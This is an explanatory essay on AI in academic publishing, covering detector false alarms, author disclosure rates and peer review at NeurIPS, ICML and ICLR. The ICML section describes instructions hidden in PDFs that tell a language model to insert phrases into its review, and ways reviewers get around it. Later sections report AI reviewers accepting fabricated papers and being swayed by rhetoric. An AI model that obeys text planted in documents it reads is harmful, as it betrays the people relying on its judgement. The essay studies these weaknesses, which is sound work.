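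The thresholds also give authors who used no AI an incentive to declare a little copy-editing, in case the detector makes a mistake. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn about the opposite problem, that authors will declare less if they suspect that declaring invites scrutiny. Both problems arise when authors have to guess how a venue will use their answers, and this wasn't in the call for papers.

### How many flags are false

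The probability that a flag is correct depends on the base rate, which here is the share of authors who broke the rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give the example of a venue with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant papers.

If 5% of authors break the rule, the detector flags 800 of the 1,000 violators and 190 of the 19,000 compliant authors, so about four flags in five are correct. If only 1% break the rule, it flags 160 of the 200 violators and 198 of the 19,800 compliant authors. More than half of the flagged authors are then innocent, although the detector's error rates have not changed. If the venue then lowers its threshold so that the false alarm rate rises to 5%, the detector wrongly flags 990 authors. If it still catches 160 violators, about six in seven of the flagged authors are innocent.

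In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f:

Share of flags that are justified = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The second term in the denominator explains the result. When violations are rare, nearly all authors are compliant, so even a small percentage of them can outnumber the violators.

False alarms were probably much less of a problem in the position track. The chairs cite internal and external audits that put Pangram's false alarm rate below 0.1%, so about one of the 969 papers would have been wrongly flagged. Even a 1% rate would produce at most ten, and the chairs acted on 301 papers. Most of those 301 very likely contained a lot of AI-generated text.

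The 22 papers in the third row may be different because they come from a group with its own base rate. As an invented example, suppose 300 authors truthfully declared that they had used no AI, and Pangram gave 1% of their papers a score of at least 0.5. Three of the 22 papers, or about one in seven, would then have been wrongly rejected. A real estimate would need the number of authors who declared no AI use and the false alarm rate at 0.5 with short windows, but the chairs published neither.

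### AI text and broken rules

Even a detector that never labels human writing as AI-written can't show whether an author broke a rule, unless the rule bans AI text. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia illustrate this with two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and has a language model correct the English, which most venues allow. The other breaks most venues' rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but then writes the review unaided. A detector will rate the first review as more likely to be AI-written.

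They propose that venues instead test whether the evidence fits a permitted way of working better than a forbidden one. A report might then include a 38% probability of forbidden drafting and a warning that the estimate is unreliable for texts under 300 words. An accused author can dispute such a statement but has nothing to answer in a bare score of 0.87.

The position track's rule nearly banned AI text, so a detector suited it better than it would suit most rules. But applying the rule still required separating copy-editing from writing, and the chairs acknowledged that these terms are ambiguous. The chairs also wanted to know whether humans were responsible for the ideas and had checked the text, which no detector measures.

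In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), Jessica Hullman uses a simple model with three types of author. Type A authors do their own thinking and much of their own writing. Type B authors leave much of both to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags almost every paper by types B and C and almost none by type A. The probability that a flagged author is type B is therefore about B's share of all authors divided by the combined share of B and C.

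With 40% type A, 40% type B and 20% type C, two-thirds of flagged papers come from type B. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, a venue should reject a flagged paper only when the probability that it comes from type B exceeds two-thirds, so this case is exactly at the threshold. If type C rises to 25% and type A falls to 35%, the probability drops to 62%, and the venue shouldn't reject on the flag alone. Hullman made up these shares, and nobody seems to know the real ones. Improving the detector wouldn't help, because types B and C produce the same kind of text.

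The NeurIPS rule forbade what types B and C both do, so the problem didn't arise until the appeal, where authors had to show that AI had added no new substance and that humans had verified the result. A type C author could apparently meet that test after having AI reword the whole paper, even though the call allowed only peripheral changes. The detector and the appeal therefore enforced somewhat different rules.

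### Objections and the burden of proof

One researcher whose paper was rejected argued that Pangram was uncalibrated and could produce false alarms, so its score was not a sound basis for rejection. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. The researcher added that the scores didn't necessarily mean AI had written those papers.

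One of the chairs' papers scored 69%, well above the 0.5 threshold for authors who declared no AI use. If the chairs had written that paper without AI and said so, their own rules could have led to its rejection. This comparison is rough because scores also depend on window length. The demonstration doesn't prove any false alarms, since the chairs may have used AI in those papers, and none of the scores would have led to rejection under the 0.8 or 0.9 thresholds.

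Writers elsewhere describe how hard it is to answer such an accusation. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026) that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she wrote entirely herself. She assured the client of this but didn't press the matter, and has since changed her writing style. Outsiders can't verify her account, but it fits Hullman's concern that writers will put effort into avoiding the features detectors flag, which has nothing to do with the quality of their thinking. A commenter on Hullman's post added that even one false alarm in 10,000 is a lot for someone whose career is at stake, and that authors now have a reason to pay detector companies to check their work beforehand.

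The chairs accepted that authors who use AI responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule. They placed the burden of proof on authors because they thought it wrong to make the research community responsible for making finer distinctions. They argued that authors who want to use AI heavily can keep records of how they worked, and those who don't can limit its use in the final draft.

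This is a fair way to divide the burden among people who chose to use AI. It is harder to defend for someone who didn't use AI and was wrongly flagged, because no choice of theirs created the burden. Authors also didn't learn which records they needed until after they had submitted. Papers were due on 6 May, the chairs' post appeared on 2 June, and evidence was due by 15 June.

Pangram recommends a softer response, at least in schools. It compares its product to a metal detector, whose alarm doesn't lead straight to an arrest, and advises teachers to talk to the student and look at the document's revision history. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose graduated responses, from a request for clarification to a sanction, and say a detector's report should never be enough for the most serious one. ICML, another machine-learning conference, enforced its rules for reviewers without a generic AI-text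 detector and had a person verify every flag, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). By contrast, a score of at least 0.9 was enough for the position track to reject a paper.

### Version histories as evidence

The 123 papers' authors could appeal by sending a link to an online copy with its version history. They had to mark one version from before they used AI, another from just after AI's most substantial edits, and the submitted paper. They also had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that later human edits reflected proper checking. The chairs said they might accept well-motivated equivalents. An author who had used no AI would need one, because there would be no "after AI" version to mark.

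Pangram examines the finished text, while a version history records how it was written. An author whose natural style resembles a language model's will fail the first check but can pass the second by showing weeks of small changes, false starts and reordered paragraphs. Yet the chairs offered the second check only to authors with papers among the 123, and not to the 22 authors who had denied using AI or said nothing and whose papers had scored as low as 0.5.

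Histories have weaknesses too. They record what happened in one document, so an author can generate text elsewhere and type it in gradually. An honest author who worked offline and overwrote each draft may have nothing to show. Fuller records, such as logs from approved AI tools or even keystrokes, would reduce doubt but also expose more of how a person thinks and works. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia think this loss of privacy should limit what venues collect. The chairs expect audit trails to become standard, and authors who know this from the start can at least keep their drafts.

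The call scheduled final decisions for 24 September, but NeurIPS has not published how many of the 123 papers were appealed successfully, withdrawn by their authors or rejected by the chairs. Successful appeals would be the best available indication of how often scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were misleading under this rule. Failed appeals would be harder to interpret, because some would come from authors who broke the rule and others from authors who had kept no drafts.

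## AI-use questionnaires at journals and conferences

The NeurIPS chairs could compare each declaration with a detector score, but journals that ask authors about AI use seldom check the answers. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) quotes the policy of the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, which requires no disclosure because its office cannot screen for AI use consistently.

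A question about AI use can be useful even if nobody checks the answers. It may prompt authors to look again at what the AI produced, as the request for patient data seems to have done at *Anaesthesia*. It can also reveal facts that the text doesn't show, such as which model wrote the analysis code. If the answer turns out to be false, the editor has a clear breach to act on. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) point out in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* that an honest answer can serve as evidence in the author's defense if a detector later flags the paper wrongly. But most of these benefits require truthful answers, and many authors who use AI apparently don't disclose it.

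### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,172 papers

He and Bu examined 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025 about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of these policies allowed it and required disclosure. Only 27 banned it. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed AI help with writing.

He and Bu estimated actual use from word frequencies. Language models use certain adjectives more often than people do, so a batch of abstracts contains more of them if models wrote part of it. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of a batch, the best guess is that AI wrote a fifth of the batch. He and Bu made this kind of calculation with all the adjectives at once. The method estimates AI's share of the whole group, but it can't identify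 which papers used AI or distinguish light polishing from wholesale drafting. Formulaic or non-native English may also raise the estimate, although three other methods showed similar trends.

In the first quarter of 2025, estimated AI use was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which had risen to 0.43%. The full-text sample has only 4,513 papers from 2025, so that rate represents at most 19 papers. With so few disclosures, chance alone could have moved the ratio to 30 or 60.

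The search also missed some disclosures. He and Bu looked for keywords and had a language model judge the passages they found, counting only statements about writing, so a disclosure of AI-written analysis code didn't count. They also missed disclosures made in a submission form or cover letter, as some journals require, because those don't appear in the published paper.

AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. Nearly all the policies allowed AI for writing, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use, though He and Bu's title treats the growth as a failure of the policies. Disclosure is a more relevant measure, and the policies seem to have had little effect on it. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, about the same as the share of journals that had one. A proper test would need the number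 of papers in each group and the date of each policy, which He and Bu didn't have.

### Why disclosure rates differ so much

Disclosures and automated detection can give very different estimates of AI use in the same journal. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* and found 15 (0.2%) that disclosed AI help with writing. Their detector flagged 195 articles, including only six of the 15. It missed the other nine, perhaps because AI had written too little of them.

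In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted authors' answers to a compulsory question about AI use at 13 journals of the same publisher. At *JAMA Network Open*, authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions, about twenty times the rate disclosed in the published articles. The two studies cover different periods, and the compulsory question also covered uses other than writing. Even so, readers of the journal probably see only a fraction of the AI use that authors declare to its editors.

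The BMJ Group has also made the question compulsory. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found that 1,431 of 25,114 manuscripts (5.7%) submitted to 49 biomedical journals in 2024 disclosed AI use. They contrast this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. The gap is so large that underreporting probably explains much of it, although the surveys asked about researchers' work in general and the form asks about one manuscript. The 31% rate they report for Europe must be a mistake, since 31% of the 6,523 European manuscripts would be about 2,000, more than the total number of disclosures.

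Disclosure is far more common in computer science and, recently, in mathematics. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to find disclosures in papers from two AI conferences, ICLR and EMNLP. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), a mathematician opened every new preprint in two fields during one week in September. Of the 152 papers, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself, eight reported using it for other purposes, and 85 had no statement.

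| Study | Where the disclosure appeared | Papers | Disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Published text, writing help only | 75,172 published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Acknowledgments, writing help only | 7,251 published 2022–2025 | 0.2% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Compulsory question | 82,829 submitted 2023–2025 | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Compulsory question | 25,114 submitted in 2024 | 5.7% |
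| De Bie | Preprint text | 152 posted in September 2026 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Paper or author checklist | 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Paper, preferably in its own section | 19,525 submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

A prominent place for the answer may help, but it can't be the main explanation, because compulsory questions at medical journals led to disclosure rates of only 3% to 6%. The computer science and mathematics papers are more recent, and their authors probably use AI more and worry less about saying so. Many journals still don't ask about AI use. According to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), 42% of researchers who had recently published an article remembered the journal asking, 40% said it hadn't, and the rest weren't sure.

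Authors also disagree about what counts as use. A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) had dictated to voice-recognition software for years because of a disability, and would resent having it classed with ChatGPT, although it is a form of AI. Matsubara (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure of AI that revises or edits a text but exempt grammar checks. A single click in a writing tool can both edit a text and check its grammar. In Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026), a survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what to disclose and only 36% kept records of their AI use.

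In the same survey, 44% feared that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Data from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) give some support to that fear. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on submissions to ten AACR journals and flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024 as containing AI text. Few of the flags are likely to be false, since the detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. Editors were substantially more likely to reject flagged manuscripts before review. The flagged manuscripts may have been weaker, though, so this doesn't show that editors punished disclosure.

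Alves (2025) reports in *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* that fewer than 25% of the AACR authors disclosed AI use, presumably meaning authors whose manuscripts were flagged. Some who didn't disclose it may have had AI translate or edit their own words and thought this didn't count. The detector couldn't distinguish such help from text that AI wrote from scratch.

In computer science, most disclosures are of harmless uses. At ICLR, 96.5% of disclosures mentioned editing the paper and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. But when Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, generating synthetic data ranked highest, at 4.02 out of 5, and editing ranked near the bottom. Editing is surely the more common use, but a disclosure rate of 64% is little evidence of how often authors disclose the uses that matter most.

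### Whether signing makes people more honest

A rule may work only briefly if no one checks compliance. In late 2023 the AACR journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. Detections of AI-generated text in reviewers' comments fell at first, then started rising again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of comments. Evanko and Di Natale give inconsistent figures for the initial drop, describing it both as more than 50% and as a fall from 46 to 34, which is 26%.

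Some institutions hope that a signature will encourage honesty. The best-known evidence was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*. It reported that people who signed an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, cheated less than people who signed at the bottom. In its field experiment, car insurance customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

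The original researchers and two colleagues then tried to repeat the result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on the same idea with 4,559 people and a direct replication with 1,235, and signing first had no effect in any of them. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data in the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted it.

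Those experiments compared signing early with signing late, so an editor can't use them to judge whether signing is better than not signing. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2025) came closer to testing that. More than 21,000 people played a game in which they could keep more money by evading tax, and most of them first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the other eleven had no significant effect.

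A well-worded pledge may therefore help a little. But an author deciding whether to mention AI has more at stake than a player in an online game, so the effect on disclosure could be smaller.

### What a better question would ask

A yes-or-no question about AI use is quick to answer and easy to count, but it doesn't distinguish a corrected comma from an invented dataset. A free-text question collects too much detail. Avi Staiman argues in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* that asking authors how they used AI produces prompt logs and screenshots that editors have neither the time nor the expertise to assess. He proposes that authors tick the tasks AI helped with and accept responsibility for the result. Statistics and code would need closer scrutiny, while writing, translation and brainstorming would need no declaration.

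Mohapatra and Pruthi also want questions about specific tasks, but they sort the tasks by the ratings from their survey. They would make disclosure mandatory for AI-proposed hypotheses, which Staiman would exempt, and recommend it for translation. They have the better case on translation, since a mistranslated dose or a lost "not" changes a finding just as faulty code does. Staiman runs a company that helps authors publish in English, so he knows the burden on them well but also has a commercial interest in the answer.

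A useful disclosure can be short. In *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), a computer scientist named the model he had used, GPT-5.6 Sol, listed its tasks, including finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and said he had written all the text himself. De Bie asks mathematicians to go further and state which theorem or lemma the AI worked on, and whether the AI explored, proved or reviewed it.

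For the invented nurse-visit report, a yes-or-no form would produce only a "yes". A form with fields for task, tool, stage and verification might produce this: "Code to merge hospital records; a named model; data preparation; the analyst ran it and saw no errors." A reviewer could then see that nobody had compared the output with the records, which is why the double count went unnoticed. The verification field is the most valuable, provided authors must say what the checker compared the output with, because an answer like "Reviewed by the author" would fit almost any paper.

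Long forms are a burden, especially if authors fill them in from memory months later. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, suggests that researchers keep a short record of the choices AI shaped, written as they work. Others could then check that record.

### What a false or copied answer does to later checks

Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlap in authorship didn't explain the repetition. According to the disclosure, a language model only polished the writing and had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, and the authors take full responsibility. The disclosure covers everything the survey respondents wanted to see, so it would pass a check for completeness. It may be true of many of the 95 papers, but authors who copy a statement haven't necessarily thought about whether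 it fits their own work. The fill-in template that Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend could encourage the same copying unless authors have to fill its blanks with details specific to their paper.

A reviewer who reads that AI had no part in the analysis has a reason to spend less time on the code. This is reliance, and the answer may not justify it. If a share u of authors used AI, a share d disclosed it and nobody disclosed falsely, the probability that an author who disclosed nothing used AI anyway is:

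(u − d) / (1 − d)

Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of the manuscripts in the BMJ Group study. If half of the manuscripts involved AI, the low end of the surveys AlFayyad and colleagues cite, then so did 47% of those without a disclosure. A "no" would have lowered an editor's estimate of the chance that a manuscript involved AI only from 50% to 47%. An editor who sent only the declared manuscripts for extra checks would have missed 89% of those that involved AI.

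## Peer review when reviewers also use AI

An editor who can't rely on authors' statements about AI still has peer review. But reviewers use AI too, often without saying so, so a conference may receive a language model's opinion instead of an expert's. Two large machine-learning conferences tried to deal with this in 2026. ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent out and punished the reviewers it caught. ICLR ran detectors on its reviews and passed the results to its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews of a group of papers and recommend a decision on each.

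### Hidden phrases at ICML

ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and had two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models altogether. The permissive policy let reviewers use one to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and they did so for 29% of main-track papers. Reviewers also stated their preferences, and according to ICML, nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the conservative one.

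To check compliance, the organisers hid an instruction in each PDF that a language model would read but a person would not see. It told the model to include two phrases in its review, which the organisers drew at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so if both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a language model. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

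The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which explains why random phrases protect honest reviewers better than a detector of AI style does. No writing habit makes a person likely to produce a randomly drawn pair of phrases. ICML put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy at 0.0001. A style detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% could wrongly flag about 53 of them.

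The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, or about 1.5% of the reviews under the conservative policy.

### What the check missed

Hidden phrases catch a reviewer who uploads the PDF and pastes the model's answer into the review form, but they miss one who deletes the instruction, rewrites the answer or uses a model only to polish notes. The model may also fail to follow the instruction, although most models followed it more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests. The trick was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. ICML wrote that the check may catch only the most careless cases.

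Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy who responded to a survey after the conference admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught. About 63% of all reviewers worked under that policy, so the 506 ICML caught were between 4% and 5% of that group. If the respondents were typical, ICML caught roughly one in six of those who broke the rule.

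Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used on position papers. Where authors had insisted on the conservative policy, Pangram classified only 51% of reviews as human-written. Grammar checkers, which the policy tolerated, may explain some of the rest. Still, those authors and their area chairs had much less reason than they thought to assume the reviews were free of AI.

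Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline AI use often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known where the limit was. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that it explicitly banned.

### Who paid for the violations

ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It had caught 51 reviewers using a model in more than half of their reviews, so it deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the pool. Area chairs then had to find replacements. They invited 486 extra main-track reviewers during the review period, presumably some of them for this reason. ICML also warned that reviewers whose own papers it had rejected might stop responding, which would leave more gaps.

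The harshest penalty was rejection of papers. ICML requires some authors to review in return for submitting, and it rejected a submission if the author designated for this duty had broken the policy. As a result, 398 reviewers and their co-authors lost 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Some of these papers already had a full set of reviews, so other reviewers' work was wasted. The other 108 flagged reviewers had no such duty for an active submission, so they lost no papers under this rule for the same conduct.

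The threat gives authors a reason to designate someone reliable, which is probably the best argument for it. But a doctoral student can do little about a senior co-author who cuts corners, and still loses the paper. ICML also said it had not judged the quality of the flagged reviews, so a reviewer who read the paper closely could receive the same penalty as one who never opened it.

### Objections to hidden instructions

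NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Hidden text can also lead reviewers to reject papers unfairly, as Auer did. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made the text visible, and he rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text to manipulate AI reviewers. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in another paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who doesn't ask may go on blaming the authors.

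The NeurIPS version may also be weaker evidence. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four of her papers, and The Transmitter quotes phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Using a few common phrases in every paper would not protect honest reviewers as well as ICML's random pairs did. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying it would make the method less effective.

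Nihar Shah, who led the ICML check and helped develop the method, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Several respondents to the ICML survey praised it but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Many proposed judging reviewers on the quality of their reviews instead, which is closer to what ICLR did.

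### Detectors as advice at ICLR

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025, while the review process was under way, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) estimated that AI had written 15,899 reviews in full and had some part in more than half of all reviews. Emi's company sells the detector behind the estimate, so it had an interest in the result. But the detector labelled none of ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated, so it probably rarely mistakes unaided writing for AI writing.

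That test doesn't cover reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 50,156 reviews in which detectors often classified such reviews as AI-written. Some of the 21% may therefore contain human judgments in a model's words.

In its first response, ICLR said it would use detectors only to decide what area chairs should look at, and would act only on concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. Its *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports that ICLR then ran two detectors on all of its roughly 76,000 reviews and emailed area chairs about those both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs were to treat this as one sign of low quality, much like a very short review. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for low quality lose their place in the reviewer pool.

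Requiring two detectors to flag a review reduces false alarms, but less so if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes. For illustration, suppose each wrongly flags 1% of human-written reviews. If all 76,000 reviews were human-written, both detectors would flag about eight of them if their errors were independent, and 760 if their errors were identical. In either case, an area chair can read the flagged reviews before anyone is penalized.

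This layer is weak because it depends on area chairs finding the time, and ICLR's had an unusually hard year. During the discussion period, a malicious user released the identities of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset the scores, froze the discussion and assigned the papers to new area chairs, who had to work out how the discussion would have ended. ICLR gave them more time, but they were judging reviews after a discussion they had not overseen. The retrospective doesn't include how many reviews both detectors flagged or how often area chairs agreed, so outsiders can't tell how well this layer worked.

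### Invented references that passed review

ICLR was stricter about invented references, which are easier to prove. Software extracted each paper's references and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and programme chairs then checked them again by hand. At least three people looked at every flagged paper. ICLR rejected all papers with confirmed invented references but let authors appeal.

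Checking whether a reference exists produces evidence that the author can test, unlike a judgment about who wrote a sentence. If the reference exists, the author can point to it. The human checks took a lot of time, but they kept the software's false alarms from leading directly to rejections.

Ordinary review does not reliably catch invented references. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted papers for the detection company GPTZero and reported the results in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the 100 confirmed invented references appeared in 53 papers, each reviewed by three to five experts. Several reviewers can therefore miss the same fault if none of them looks up the references. The miss rate is unknown because nobody has counted the papers that reviewers rejected for invented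 references.

Other fields of computing have the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One SIGCSE TS reference had a real title and venue but the wrong authors, all prominent in the field. A reviewer who recognised the names could easily have taken it for genuine.

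*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that screening before review also misses most invented references, although moderators of the preprint server arXiv reject manuscripts containing them at a higher rate than others. Journals at all levels of prestige have published such references, which then spread through bibliographic databases that researchers and AI systems treat as factual. This re-entry could eventually weaken ICLR's check, which relies on similar databases.

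Asking a language model to check references from memory would be a poor substitute for looking them up. In *GhostCite* (2026), models judged citations correctly 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### When authors and reviewers use similar models

An author and a reviewer who use the same model share its blind spots, as the section on correlated errors explains. Peer review adds a further problem because the author has usually run the model first. Suppose a draft has 100 errors and the model finds 80, which the author corrects. A reviewer who then runs the same model is looking for the 20 errors it missed. If the model always misses the same errors, it finds nothing in the review, even though it found 80% of the errors in the original draft. A human reviewer who can spot half of the remaining errors would find ten.

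If the model finds no problems, the reviewer may take that as a sign that the paper is sound. Emi makes the related point that most authors probably ask a model for comments before submitting, so an AI review's criticisms largely repeat what they have already heard.

Authors can also adapt to what models rate highly. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might reinforce itself. In its mathematical model, x is the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted and y is the share of reviews based on superficial signs of quality. The advantage of writing for acceptance is α + βy, which is positive once y exceeds −α/β. The advantage of superficial reviewing is γ + κx, which rises with x because mass-produced papers add to reviewers' workload, and is positive once x exceeds −γ/κ.

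With α and γ negative and thresholds of, for example, 40% for y and 50% for x, a field with both shares at 30% drifts back towards careful work. If both start at 60%, the field drifts away from careful work, and nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Nobody has measured the thresholds, and Liu and colleagues present this as a warning about a mechanism, without predicting what will happen to any conference.

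### Experiments on AI reviewers

In laboratory tests, AI reviewers have accepted papers with no research behind them. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had one AI system fabricate papers without running any experiments and a panel of three models review them. The panel accepted up to 82% of the papers at a lenient threshold. At a stricter threshold, meant to match ICLR's real acceptance rate of about 32%, it accepted between 32% and 67%, depending on the method of fabrication. The reviewing models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best models.

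The models often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a passing score. Jiang and colleagues then explicitly told them to look for fabrication in a mix of real and fabricated papers. The share of papers that drew a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. They recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper is accepted.

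Rewording can raise scores too. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without adding any research. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. Most changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support.

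Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested the same idea with newer models and 120 ICLR papers. They found a less uniform effect, whose size and even direction depended on the reviewing model. Giving more prominence to reported comparisons raised scores by 0.29 points on average, while more cautious claims of novelty lowered them by 0.35. An author could therefore lose points for describing modest work modestly. Telling reviewers to be strict lowered scores overall but did not consistently make the reviewers harder to sway. Human reviewers may have a similar bias, but these experiments only tested AI reviewers.

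### Evidence from real conferences

AI reviews differed less from other reviews at a real conference than in simulations. In simulations by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores, and their reviews of different papers were far more alike than people's. Among real ICLR 2026 reviews, those that a detector classified as fully AI-generated were only slightly more alike than the rest (0.486 against 0.467 on a similarity scale). One possible reason is that conference reviewers use different models and prompts, and may edit the results.

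Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 ICLR papers that had both kinds of review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that people judge quality better, because area chairs based their decisions partly on these same scores. Most reviews were also not fully AI-generated, so the human average probably drew on more reviews per paper and was less noisy.

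Laboratory and conference results can even differ in direction. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. At ICLR, Emi found that papers with more AI text received lower scores, though people wrote or helped write most of those reviews.

The best evidence on reviewing policies is a randomised experiment at ICML, which found that permitting some AI use made almost no difference to acceptance rates or average scores. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, Kim and colleagues moved 1,686 at random to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one, which allowed some AI use. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale.

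The experiment does not rule out an effect of AI use itself. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35% under the permissive one, so the policies changed AI involvement in only about one review in eight. For papers with reviews from both groups, the margin of error on the difference in scores was about 0.07 points. If the policy affected scores only through AI involvement, AI could have raised or lowered the score of each affected review by roughly half a point without the experiment detecting it.

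### The case for AI help in reviewing

Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. At ICML, 76% of reviewers who used a language model said it saved them time, and the same share said it improved their reviews. These self-assessments may be too favourable. Area chairs rated reviews 0.08 points higher on a five-point range for papers under the permissive policy, but longer reviews explained about half of that difference. When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the difference disappeared.

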